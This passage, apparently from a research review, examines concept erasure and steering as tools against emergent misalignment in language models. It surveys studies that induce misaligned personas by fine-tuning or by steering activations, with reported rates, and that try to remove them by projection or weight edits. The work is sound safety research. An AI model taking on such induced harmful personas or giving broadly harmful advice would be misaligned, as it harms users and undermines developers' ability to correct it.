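HSIC is a kernel measure of dependence that equals zero only if the code and the label are independent, and λ sets its weight. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the encoder can leave it out of the code without making the reconstruction worse. Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction and independence were both perfect, the method would remove the concept and preserve everything else. The proof assumes that everything else is independent of the concept, but gender and profession are not independent of each other.

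In practice the method works well. On BERT's biography vectors, it brought gender accuracy to about 56% while keeping profession accuracy at about 74%, although the paper reports the best of five training runs. On the tweets, a statistical test detected no dependence between code and race in 20 samples of 1,000 tweets each. With 5,000 tweets per sample, it detected dependence in 10 of 20 samples in one version of the dataset and 13 of 20 in another, when about one false alarm would be normal. Some information about race therefore survived, but too little to help the probes much.

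Simai and colleagues also show that an edit can lower a probe's accuracy without removing any information. They took the final-layer state of the language model Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of each prompt, with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic prompts. A fresh probe detected toxicity from the unedited states with 86.8% accuracy. After MiMiC, an affine edit that matches the mean and covariance of one class to those of the other, a fresh probe reached 71.3%. But MiMiC is invertible, so anyone who knows the map can undo it, and doing so raised accuracy back to 84.9%. Since the restored states can be computed from the edited ones, the edited states still contained the information, and a better probe could have found it without the inverse.

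Two simpler edits, which shift states by a constant vector, raised probe accuracy to 99.2% and 100%. This is likely because the shift depends on a state's original class and so marks the state with that class.

The right target for toxicity is also above 50%. Simai and colleagues sorted the prompts into 20 topics and found that topic alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy. An eraser that pushed accuracy much lower would have to destroy information about the prompt's topic. Their autoencoder, whose 512-number code can't be inverted, left toxicity predictable with 77.1% accuracy, but the model can't produce usable text from the reconstructed states.

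### Thirteen language models and three concepts

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, with 119 settings. Of these, 39 use vectors from the middle layers of language models. They pair each of 13 models, ranging from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, with three concepts: the gender of a person in a biography, the safety of a response, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The other 80 settings use vectors of face images, and the concepts are 40 attributes such as baldness.

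MANCE starts from the idea that natural activations lie near a curved surface, and that moving a vector along this surface does less damage than moving it off. It repeats four steps for 60 rounds:

1. Train an MLP to predict the concept, or reuse the one from a recent round.
2. Find the direction in which a small change to each vector would most alter the MLP's prediction.
3. Look up the vector's nearest neighbours among the unedited activations, and keep only the part of that direction along which the neighbours vary.
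4. Remove the vector's component along the result, moving it by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the class variances differ most. The table gives the average accuracy of a fresh MLP over the 13 models. For MANCE++, it uses the best round that lowered accuracy on a control task by no more than five points.

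| Concept | Guessing the most common label | LEACE | LEACE and variance step | MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% |
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |

For sycophancy, nearly everything LEACE left behind was a difference in variance, as in the example with values at −1 and +1. Erasing gender and safety also required the iterative procedure. Restricting that procedure to directions in which the neighbours vary seems to matter, since the probe scored 6 to 10 points above guessing without the restriction, compared with at most 1.6 points for MANCE++.

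The averages hide large differences between models. After LEACE, the probe detected sycophancy no better than chance in all three Qwen2.5 models, but it was still 92.0% accurate in Mistral-7B, where chance is 55.1%. A test of linear erasure on one model is therefore weak evidence about the same concept in another.

These results probably make MANCE++ look somewhat better than it is. The probe that tests the erasure has 128 hidden units, while the one that MANCE trains against has 512. Avitan and colleagues also choose the best round on the same test data they use to report results. The method works less well when the concept is closely correlated with what it should preserve. MANCE++ had an edit that lowered accuracy on the control attributes by no more than one point for 39 of 40 face attributes when the controls were the least correlated ones, but for only 19 when they were the most correlated.

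### Answer correctness and the choice of data

Even a linear probe may detect an erased concept again on different data. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's activations distinguish correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. In five models, R-LACE reduced a linear probe's AUC from 0.80–0.97 to 0.48–0.51. INLP weakened detection only gradually, and removing the first direction caused the largest drop.

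Removing one direction is always enough to defeat linear probes for a binary concept, so the success of R-LACE does not mean that the models use only one direction for correctness. To estimate how many dimensions matter, Cho and colleagues swapped part of the activation between a correct and an incorrect example and checked whether the predicted correctness flipped. The swap worked best with one to five dimensions, depending on the model.

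Before erasure, nonlinear classifiers predicted correctness no better than the linear probe, which suggests that correctness has a simple geometry. A nonlinear probe might still recover something after erasure, because a weak nonlinear signal that adds little to a strong linear one may become useful once the linear one is gone.

The correctness direction also changes with the dataset. A probe trained on TruthfulQA scored below chance on HaluEval, a dataset of questions and passages with true and invented answers. A probe trained on HaluEval reached an AUC of 0.99 there. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was only 0.08. Projecting out one direction would leave the other with more than 99% of its squared length, so an eraser fitted on TruthfulQA should hardly affect the correctness direction in HaluEval.

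### Leakage within task classes

A linear probe can also succeed on the data used to fit LEACE if it is applied separately within each class of another label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers hospitals that share vector representations of chest X-rays so that others can diagnose pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The hospitals want to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for pneumothorax. They could equalise the means of patients with and without a tube over the whole dataset, as LEACE does, or within each diagnosis. The paper proves that if the tube and the diagnosis are associated, no representation can satisfy both conditions and still let a linear classifier predict the diagnosis.

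To see why, suppose that the means are equal within each diagnosis. Let m₁ be the mean vector of patients with pneumothorax and m₀ the mean of those without. The overall means of patients with and without a tube then differ by

β(m₁ − m₀)

where β is the difference in how common pneumothorax is between the two groups. If β is not zero, the overall means can agree only if m₁ = m₀, and then the diagnosis is linearly guarded too.

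LEACE gives patients with and without a tube the same overall mean, so unless it also erases the diagnosis, the two groups must still differ among patients with the same diagnosis. Suppose that 80% of patients with a tube have pneumothorax, compared with 20% of those without, and that pneumothorax adds 1 to some coordinate. For the overall means to match, patients with a tube must average 0.6 lower on that coordinate than patients with the same diagnosis but no tube. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can use this difference to guess who has a tube.

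He and colleagues found such leakage after LEACE in all four vision encoders they tested on pairs of face attributes. In the X-rays, tube status was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attack on the erased vectors did worse overall than guessing from the diagnosis alone, a result that would normally be reassuring. Their variant of LEACE instead removes the mean differences within each diagnosis and recovers most of the diagnostic accuracy that ordinary LEACE loses.

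### Where linear erasure is enough

Linear erasure works well when an application only compares distances between vectors. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) studied collections that mix documents from several sources, such as newspaper articles and summaries of bills. Algorithms that cluster these documents by distance tend to group them by source instead of topic. After LEACE removed the source information from the embeddings, the groups matched the topics better for all ten embedding models and all four combinations of sources. The share of documents that belonged to the main topic of their group rose by 0.1 to 19.2 percentage points.

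In a multilingual search, the share of documents whose top result was the correct counterpart rose from 18% to 83% after LEACE removed language information. Fan and colleagues found no loss on standard retrieval tests that they had not used to fit the eraser. An MLP might still identify the source or the language, but that doesn't matter here because the distances between documents no longer depend mainly on either.

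### From demographic attributes to misalignment

None of these experiments erases emergent misalignment, and they differ from that setting in ways that affect how much one can infer from them. In the demographic tests, a frozen encoder produces one vector per text, and the label is a fixed fact about that text. A misalignment label is a judge's score for a whole answer, which may run to hundreds of tokens. Fitting an eraser requires deciding which tokens and layers that score applies to, and many tokens in a misaligned answer are probably no different from those in an aligned one. Even the safety labels in the MANCE experiments describe responses that a model reads, whereas misalignment is a disposition that affects what the model writes.

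Misalignment rates also differ greatly between questions, so pooling answers to many questions creates the same problem as pooling patients with different diagnoses. An eraser may equalise the overall means but leave aligned and misaligned answers to the same question linearly separable. A careful test would run the probe within each question and compare its overall accuracy with that of predicting from the question alone, as Simai and colleagues did with topic and toxicity.

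To change behavior, erasure has to hide the concept from the model's own later layers rather than from a newly trained classifier. Those layers haven't been trained to find what remains after an edit, so a model might behave well even if an MLP can still detect misalignment in its activations. But they also have access to information that a probe on a single vector lacks. Simai and colleagues edited only the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B because attention to unedited tokens in later layers partly undoes an earlier edit.

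Further fine-tuning can also change the model. It updates the later layers by gradient descent, the same way a probe is trained, but with far more parameters. The MLP that identified race in 84.5% of the tweets after LEACE was trained for at most 20 passes over the data. If misalignment is similarly easy to recover after erasure, later training could teach the model to use it again, even if the erased model behaves well at first.

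## Whether misalignment occupies a few shared directions

A linear eraser removes only the directions its operator has chosen, so it matters whether different misaligned models rely on the same ones. Several directions can each make a model misaligned. Models trained on similar kinds of bad advice change in similar ways, but models trained on code share much less with them, and part of the apparent overlap comes from the uneven spread of activations. Erasing one direction per layer may be enough for a misaligned model that a developer can already examine, but it probably won't cover misalignment from untested datasets.

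### The search through GPT-4o's latents

Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona by comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation down into a few active features out of a very large dictionary. These features are called latents, and each has its own direction in the residual stream. Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using some of the model's pre-training text. It had 2.1 million latents, which they narrowed down in steps:

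1. They ran the models on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misalignment and measured how much fine-tuning raised each latent's average activation. They averaged the increases over nine misaligned models and kept 1,000 latents with large increases.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o along each of the 1,000 directions and kept the latents that produced the most misaligned answers.
3. They adjusted the steering strength for each remaining latent so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. The ten latents with the strongest effect were left.
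4. They interpreted these ten by reading the texts that activated each one most.

The toxic persona latent responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, and also to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a persona. Steering GPT-4o towards this latent makes it answer in the style of a comically evil character, and steering misaligned models away from it reduces their misalignment. The change in the latent's activation also separated all the misaligned models in this comparison from all the aligned ones.

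However, directions other than the toxic persona are also involved. Several of the other nine latents represent sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. The directions of the main persona latents are more similar to each other than those of random latents, but they are distinct and affect behaviour differently. The toxic persona latent makes GPT-4o recommend more illegal actions but doesn't increase its factual errors, while one of the sarcasm latents does.

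The fine-tuned models also differ from one another. Models trained on obviously bad advice tend to activate sarcasm latents, while those trained on subtly bad advice tend to activate a latent for understatement. No single latent reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) also found that models with similar misalignment rates can behave very differently.

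In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared models trained on bad medical, legal or security advice with models trained on good advice from the same field, to cancel out changes due to the subject matter. They then steered about 30 promising features per model, and a fifth caused misalignment. Random features from the same pool almost never did.

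Steering Gemma 3 27B with one feature, which activates on requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant, made 62% of its answers to the eight standard questions misaligned, while fine-tuning never produced more than 35%. In Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest features each caused a different kind of misalignment, such as megalomania or rigid views about gender. How much a feature increased during fine-tuning did not predict how much misalignment steering with it would cause, so a search that keeps only the features that increased most may miss important directions.

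Successful steering shows that a direction is sufficient to cause misalignment, but not that every misaligned model uses that direction or that a model would behave well without it.

### A persona subspace in an unmodified model

Nadaf looked for shared directions in the released Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model answers a question under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then runs that answer back through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as careful. Because the answer is identical both times, the difference in activations over its tokens can only come from the descriptions of the writer.

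Nadaf did this with 12 questions in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. Taking the average difference for each question at each of 24 layers gives 288 vectors per domain. A singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors, reduces these to a four-dimensional subspace. If the columns of U₁ and U₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two such subspaces, their overlap is

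overlap = ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖² / 4

The overlap between two subspaces is the average squared cosine of the angles between them, so it is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average over the six pairs of domains was 0.513, and no pair was below 0.479. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space would have an average overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078, so the measured average is 657 times chance.

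The result is less specific to personas than that ratio makes it look. Nadaf repeated the procedure with system prompts that differed in writing style or in topic. The style subspaces overlapped across domains by 0.801, more than the persona subspaces did. Even the topic subspaces overlapped by 0.455, about 580 times chance. Almost any contrast between system prompts may therefore produce subspaces that overlap far more than chance.

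Nadaf's better evidence for a distinct persona structure comes from comparing the persona, style and topic contrasts. Combining the four domains gives an eight-dimensional core for each type of contrast. The persona core overlaps the style core by only 0.182 and the topic core by 0.097, so it is mostly distinct from both.

The persona core also captures 89 to 94% of each domain's subspace. Nadaf again lists 0.00078 as the chance level, but this is too low because the core was built from those same subspaces. Even if the four subspaces were perpendicular, their best eight-dimensional summary would capture half of each on average. A stricter test would build the core from three domains and measure how much of the fourth it captures.

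A second measurement used three misaligned versions of the same model, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Nadaf measured how fine-tuning had shifted each model's activations and removed a component common to all three. The remaining shifts had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random LoRA updates. This is strong evidence that the three models changed in the same way, but the change may not be entirely misalignment. All three datasets also train the model to give short pieces of advice, which random updates don't control for, so models fine-tuned on good advice would be a better control.

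Finally, Nadaf added the persona subspace to the activations of the unmodified model at five increasing doses. Averaged over 83 groups of questions, 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% of answers were misaligned, and at least 98% were coherent. A model fine-tuned on bad data reached 27.7% misaligned answers on the same questions. A random vector of equal length caused no misalignment at any dose. An unmodified model can therefore already represent a character that gives broadly harmful answers, and adding a few directions is enough to produce those answers.

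### Directions from the misaligned models' own answers

Drake and Eberstadt instead started from the behaviour of misaligned models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and on the same three kinds of bad advice. For each dataset, they took the difference in mean activations between misaligned and aligned answers. They then compared these directions after whitening, which makes the activations vary equally in every direction.

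Whitening can make two nearly parallel directions perpendicular. Suppose activations have two independent coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 1 within each group of answers. The mean activations of misaligned and aligned answers differ by (10, 1) in dataset A and by (10, −1) in dataset B. The raw cosine between these directions is 99/101, or about 0.98, because the first coordinate is much larger than the second. Whitening here divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1).

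The whitened cosine determines whether an eraser fitted on one dataset would stop a linear probe from detecting the other dataset's direction. The best linear classifier for B has weights (0.1, −1), which give A's direction a score of 0.1·10 − 1·1 = 0. Removing A's direction therefore leaves this classifier's scores unchanged, even though it deletes 96% of the squared length of B's direction. More generally, if the spread within each group is the same and ρ is the whitened cosine, removing one direction leaves a linear probe with a fraction 1 − ρ² of the other's squared separation, measured in standard deviations.

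The last column of the table applies this formula to Drake and Eberstadt's cosines.

| Directions compared | Whitened cosine | Squared separation left for a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Code, different training seeds | 0.75–0.84 | 29–44% |
| Code and medical | 0.27 | 93% |
| Medical and financial | 0.12 | 99% |
| Code and sports | 0.11 | 99% |
| Medical and sports | 0.10 | 99% |
| Financial and sports | 0.04 | 99.8% |
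| Code and financial | 0.03 | 99.9% |

The financial and sports directions had a raw cosine of 0.57, but nearly all of that similarity came from a few directions in which activations vary a lot. Even for two fine-tunes on the same insecure code, one starting from the base model and one from the instruction-tuned model, the cosine between their directions fell from 0.80 to 0.31 after whitening. All six pairs of datasets still overlapped more than a control unrelated to misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the datasets partly share a subspace, but each mostly uses its own direction within it.

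They estimated each direction from only 38 to 177 misaligned answers, though each half of the answers gave nearly the same direction. The training seed adds more uncertainty, with the overlap between the code and medical advice directions ranging from 0.18 to 0.30 across seeds. The code direction came from a LoRA fine-tune and the other three from full fine-tuning, but this probably doesn't explain the low overlaps, since the most similar pair includes the code direction. All the answers respond to the same eight questions, so the directions may describe misalignment on those questions better than misalignment in general.

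Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether a direction works in another model, and found a small but real effect. They took directions from misaligned models and added them to models that shared only their pre-training. In three training runs, an average of 2.83% of all answers to the eight questions became misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. A fourth run had produced too few misaligned answers to estimate a direction. On 20 new questions, 6.3% of answers were misaligned with the injected direction, 3.4% with the random direction and 3.8% with no injection.

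The same direction produced no misaligned answers in 800 attempts on the unmodified instruction-tuned model. A persona vector built from contrasting system prompts, much like Nadaf's, raised the rate of misaligned answers to 11.5% at the same strength. The whitened cosine between the two directions was only 0.07 to 0.17, so two largely different directions can both cause misalignment, and which one works depends partly on the model.

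### Data format and domain-specific directions

The format of the training data seems to explain some of the disagreement. Soligo and colleagues (2025) claimed that misalignment directions converge across datasets, with cosines mostly above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this for datasets written as advice or ordinary conversation. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the average cosine was 0.77 between the medical and financial directions, but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions.

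Li and colleagues then rewrote some datasets in another format while keeping their content. In one example, a question about musical taste became a request for a Python function that returns the assistant's favourite music. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the direction from bad medical advice had a cosine of only 0.46 with the direction from the same advice rewritten as code. Changing the format also cut misalignment rates by about half on average. Datasets may therefore produce similar directions partly because they share a conversation format. Removing a direction taken from another dataset could even make a model more misaligned. When Li and colleagues ablated the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, its misalignment rate rose from 4.48% to 15.28%.

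They also question whether emergent misalignment is a general evil persona. The closer a prompt was to the training data in the original model's activations, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models with an evil system prompt showed no such pattern on average. This difference is a reason for caution about persona directions built from system prompts, such as Nadaf's. But the difference nearly disappeared in Olmo, where the evil prompt gave a correlation of −0.66, almost the same as fine-tuning.

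Some misalignment has no common direction even among datasets of the same format. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on advice that was appropriate in its original setting but harmful elsewhere. For example, a model trained on advice that researchers should keep their data may then advise an app developer to keep users' private data. They studied three such domains (privacy, gender equality and physical safety) in four models from the Llama and Qwen families. On questions about gender equality, training raised the misalignment rate from at most 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1%.

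The misalignment directions for the three domains were nearly perpendicular, which shows that a judge can give answers the same "misaligned" label even when they don't share a direction. An eraser fitted to emergent misalignment would probably miss these cases. The result is compatible with the evidence for a shared direction in emergent misalignment, because the training data here was harmless and the bad behaviour stayed narrow. No model gave more than 2.0% misaligned answers on the eight standard questions.

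### Shared attention heads

Misaligned models might also share the components that produce these directions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* looks for shared attention heads, which move information between tokens, in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, again trained on medical, financial and sports advice. For each of 368 heads, the experiment replaces the head's output in the original model with its output in the fine-tuned model, then measures how far this moves a later activation towards the misalignment direction.

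Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in all three models. Random rankings would almost never agree this much. But the models started from the same weights, and the experiment estimated every direction from the same pairs of answers, which the medical model had written. Some agreement was therefore likely even if the models became misaligned in somewhat different ways.

The heads do affect behaviour. In the next test, the original model's head outputs replaced those of each misaligned model while it answered nine questions 16 times each.

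| Training data | Misaligned before | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The share of coherent answers did not fall. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. Giving one model the heads' outputs from another reproduced, on average, 59 to 119% of the effect that the first model's own heads had on its preference for prewritten misaligned answers.

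This supports a common mechanism for the three advice datasets, at least in one small model. It does not show that they share a direction, because one head can write many different directions to the residual stream. The experiment also did not include insecure code, and Li and colleagues found almost no similarity between the insecure-code direction and the medical one.

### How far the methods explain the disagreement

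Nadaf's 0.513 is an average squared cosine, while Drake and Eberstadt's 0.27 is an unsquared cosine. Nadaf's figure corresponds to a cosine of about 0.72, and squaring 0.27 gives 0.07, so on either scale the gap between the studies is larger than the difference between the published numbers. Part of the gap comes from whitening, which Drake and Eberstadt applied and Nadaf did not.

The two methods also measure different things. Nadaf applies the same contrast between reckless and careful writers in all four domains, so the overlap mainly shows that the model represents this contrast similarly across domains. Drake and Eberstadt's directions come from the answers of a particular fine-tuned model, so they include both its general harmfulness and patterns specific to its dataset. Both results would be compatible with a small shared component and a large dataset-specific one.

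Data format can explain some of the rest, including why the three advice models look alike in Nadaf's measurement and in the study of attention heads, and why code looks different in Li and colleagues' work. But it can't explain why Drake and Eberstadt found the largest whitened overlap between code and medical advice, or almost none between financial and sports advice. To separate the effects of whitening, format and extraction method, someone would have to apply both extraction methods to the same models and report overlaps with and without whitening.

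### How many directions an eraser must cover

A developer who already has a misaligned model has little need to know whether other models share its misalignment direction, because removing the difference in means computed from the model's own answers is enough for linear guardedness at a given layer. If the model has several kinds of misalignment, such as illegal advice and sarcasm, guarding each separately requires removing up to one direction per kind.

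A developer who wants to prevent misalignment needs the directions before training starts. Low overlap between the likely sources is manageable if those sources are known. Four unrelated datasets would require erasing only four directions out of 5,120, though removing even a few could damage useful abilities that depend on them. Estimating each direction from several training runs would also help because, judging by the cosines between seeds, erasing a direction from one run would leave 29 to 44% of the squared separation in the next.

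Shared directions matter most when the type of harmful data is unknown. If Nadaf's persona subspace underlies most emergent misalignment, a developer could extract it once from the original model and use it against unseen datasets. If Drake and Eberstadt's whitened overlaps are the better guide, a probe could still find nearly all of the separation that a new dataset creates after the developer erased directions collected from known datasets. Erasure might still improve the model's behavior, but testing this requires erasing the directions and sampling new answers.

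## Erasing the directions from a model already misaligned

Projecting a misalignment direction out of a finished model's activations makes misaligned answers less common, but many remain. In two experiments with random controls, this removed about half of the misalignment from one model and about a third from another. Some directions can make an ordinary model misaligned, but removing them from a misaligned model does not help. Attempts to build the erasure into the weights have done worse, although they changed only a small part of the network.

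### Ablation while the model answers

Drake and Eberstadt tested ablation on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct after fully fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. Their fully fine-tuned insecure-code model was misaligned too rarely to show a reduction. They took the difference in mean activations between the medical model's own misaligned and aligned answers, and projected it out while the model answered the eight standard questions. The table gives misaligned answers as a share of all 800 answers in each condition, from two separate runs.

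| Direction removed | Layers | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.4% | 21.0% |
| Random direction | One band | About 22% | – |
| The model's own direction | One band | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| The model's own direction | All | 3.1% | – |
| Persona vector from system prompts | Last layer | – | 27.3% |
| Persona vector from system prompts | All | – | 7.6% |

Ablation at all layers also made the model less coherent. Incoherent answers can't count as misaligned, so the rates of 3.1% and 7.6% overstate the improvement. For the persona vector, the loss of coherence seems to explain the whole improvement. Only 26% of answers were still coherent prose, so a rate of 7.6% overall means about 29% of the coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 29.5% for the same model without ablation.

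Erasing the insecure-code model's direction did not reduce the medical model's misalignment either. Li and colleagues saw a similar ablation make another medical model worse. But Drake and Eberstadt report that Soligo and colleagues (2025) successfully transferred an ablation from one fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to two others, so transfer may work when the models' directions are similar enough.

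These failures are useful as controls. A random direction in a 5,120-dimensional space holds on average 0.02% of an activation's squared length, so removing it hardly changes anything. The insecure-code direction and the persona vector can both affect behaviour, but removing them didn't help. The size of the edit therefore doesn't seem to fully explain why removing the model's own direction reduces misalignment. However, the result comes from a single fine-tuned model, and the direction came from answers to the same eight questions used in the test, so the reduction may be smaller on other questions.

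Nadaf ran the same kind of test with the persona subspace extracted from the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has up to four dimensions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. Projecting this subspace out of a published misaligned version of the model lowered the misalignment rate from 27.9% to 17.7%, averaged over 83 groups of questions. Nadaf reports a relative reduction of 36.0%, with a 95% interval of 16.6 to 51.9%. Projecting out a random subspace of equal rank gave a rate of 28.2%. This control has the same weakness as a random direction, and Nadaf did not run a control that removes an equal share of the activations.

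Ablation worked completely in one special case, a model made misaligned by a single steering direction. After Nadaf removed the subspace, none of the model's 2,800 answers were misaligned. This is unsurprising if the steering direction lies mostly inside the subspace, because the projection then deletes most of what the steering added. Fine-tuning evidently changes a model in a more complex way than adding a single direction.

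### Negative steering in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues suppressed misalignment in fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o by steering instead of projection. They subtracted a multiple of a latent's direction from every token's activation at the middle layer. As in their search for latents, they capped incoherent answers at 10%. All ten latents on their final list, including the toxic persona latent, could reduce misalignment across several misaligned models. The paper plots these reductions without stating their sizes.

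Projection sets an activation's component along the direction to 0, whereas negative steering of strength α lowers it by α. In the earlier example, where aligned answers average 5 and misaligned answers 9, projection moves both averages to 0. Steering lowers both by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 4 whatever the strength. With α = 4 the averages become 1 and 5, and with α = 12 they become −7 and −3.

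Negative steering therefore erases nothing in the sense of linear guardedness. Subtracting the same vector from every activation leaves the covariance with the label unchanged:

Cov(h − αv, Z) = Cov(h, Z)

After steering, a new linear probe could separate a fixed set of aligned and misaligned answers just as well as before. The model's behaviour can still improve, because later layers respond to the component's actual value, not only to the difference between groups. Projection has nearly the opposite result in Drake and Eberstadt's medical model, where it equalises the group means at the layers where they fitted the direction but leaves half of the misaligned answers.

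Successful steering is also weaker evidence that a model's misalignment depended on the direction, because a large α can push the component well below its normal range and impose a new behaviour. For example, steering hard away from a comic-villain direction might produce harmless answers even in a model whose misalignment depends on other directions. This could partly explain why Wang and colleagues' latents worked across models while Drake and Eberstadt's directions did not, although the models and methods differ in many other ways.

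### Why a direction can induce misalignment but not remove it

The same directions often perform very differently in the two kinds of test.

| Direction | Effect when added | Effect when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona vector from system prompts | 11.5% misaligned answers in the unmodified instruct model | No real reduction in the medical model |
| Insecure-code direction | Some misalignment in the base model, none in 800 answers from the instruct model | No reduction in the medical model |
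| Medical model's own direction | Small effect in the base model, clear only at the highest dose | From 21.4% to 9.8% in the medical model |
| Nadaf's persona subspace | Up to 45.4% misaligned answers in the unmodified model | From 27.9% to 17.7% in a fine-tuned model |

A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives a misaligned answer whenever a + b is greater than 1, where a and b are its components along two directions. Both start at 0, so adding 2 along the first direction is enough to make the model misaligned. But if fine-tuning instead raises a to 0.3 and b to 1.5, removing the first direction leaves a + b at 1.5, and the model is still misaligned.

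Removing a direction can also work when adding it doesn't. If misalignment requires both a and b to be greater than 1, removing either direction from a misaligned model ends the misalignment, but adding only one to an ordinary model does nothing. The medical model's own direction looks somewhat like this, because it is the best of Drake and Eberstadt's directions to remove and a weak one to add. The comparison isn't exact, since they added it to the base model and removed it from a fine-tuned instruct model. The persona vector was also at a disadvantage in the removal test because its selected band was the last layer, where ablation can change the output but none of the computation that led to it.

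One possible explanation for the misalignment that survives ablation is that other directions also carry it. Drake and Eberstadt found some support for this by keeping only the largest components of the medical model's weight change. Misalignment returned gradually as they kept more components, and approached its full rate only at high rank. The fine-tuning therefore did not depend on one or two dominant components, although the rank of a weight change is not the same as the number of directions that carry misalignment in the activations.

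Nadaf projected the subspace out at only three of 48 layers, so the layers between those may also have rebuilt what the ablation removed. Drake and Eberstadt got a lower rate when they ablated every layer, which fits this explanation, but the model also became less coherent, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is real.

A third possibility is that later layers make nonlinear use of information that projection leaves behind, such as differences in variance. None of these experiments isolates this effect.

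Some of the remaining two-thirds may persist because the subspace was poorly chosen. Nadaf derives the subspace from prompts that describe reckless and careful writers, so it may miss part of the direction in which a particular fine-tuned model changed. Nadaf leaves open whether the remainder arises through other mechanisms or whether the inference-time projection is too weak to remove it.

### Three edits to the weights

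Nadaf also tried to build the erasure into the weights, using three edits that project a chosen subspace out of the matrices' outputs. To match the effect of ablation at every layer, an edit would have to change every matrix that writes to the residual stream. But two of the edits change only six of the 96 such matrices in the model's layers, two in each of layers 18, 24 and 30. Those two edits also start from the original aligned model, so only the third is an attempt to repair a misaligned model.

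Nadaf did not sample answers from the edited models. The measure is a log-probability margin, which compares two prewritten answers to the same prompt:

margin = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

A higher margin means the model gives relatively more probability to the misaligned answer. Margins are measured in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the ratio of the misaligned answer's probability to the other answer's by about 2.7. The original model's average margin was −79.4 nats, and the published misaligned fine-tunes raised it by about 30 nats.

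A model should be able to write a villain's dialogue without being misaligned itself. To test whether the two can be separated, Nadaf extracted one direction for being a misaligned assistant and another for quoting a bad character on request, then removed the second from the first. About 99% of the first direction remained, so the two directions are nearly orthogonal. Nadaf then projected the remainder out of the six matrices of the original model.

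Erasing the directions lowered the margin for misaligned answers by 0.23 nats and a similar margin for portraying bad characters by 0.46. The erasure therefore seemed to damage the ability to portray bad characters, which should be kept, more than it reduced misalignment, but the interval for the difference (−0.84 to 0.35) includes zero. Both changes are tiny compared with the 30 nats that fine-tuning adds. The experiment found no selective benefit, but it was too imprecise to rule one out.

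Nadaf took three misaligned models, trained on medical, financial and sports advice, and subtracted the part of each model's weight change that writes into the persona subspace. This did not reduce misalignment more than it reduced performance on the narrow task in any of the models, and in two of them it reduced narrow-task performance more.

This is probably because there was very little to subtract. The persona component made up only 0.3% of the weight change. The edit used a 12-dimensional subspace, and a random subspace of that size would hold about 0.23% of the squared size of a change spread evenly over all 5,120 dimensions. Fine-tuning therefore hardly changed the weights directly in the persona subspace.

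Subtracting the direct component leaves the rest of the weight change, which can still move activations along the persona directions indirectly. A changed matrix in an early layer can alter the input to a later matrix, which may then write more strongly along those directions even though its own weights are the same. Drake and Eberstadt's measurements suggest that the problem isn't limited to one model. In their insecure-code LoRA model, the share of the weight change's squared norm along the misalignment direction was 3.7 times the chance level, but still only about 0.07%.

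**Projection and the reconstitution test.** For the last edit, Nadaf projected the 12-dimensional persona subspace out of the six matrices in the original model. The reconstitution test then measures how easily misalignment can be brought back:

1. Add the leading persona direction to the activations at layers 18, 24 and 30, in doses of up to 30% of their typical length.
2. Find the smallest dose that raises the margin by more than 4 nats above the same model's starting point. This is the onset dose.
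3. Measure how steeply the margin rises with the dose.
4. Extract the persona directions again from the edited model, in case the behaviour has moved to a new subspace, and repeat the test with them.

If the edit had removed the disposition, reviving it should take a larger dose, or the margin should rise more slowly.

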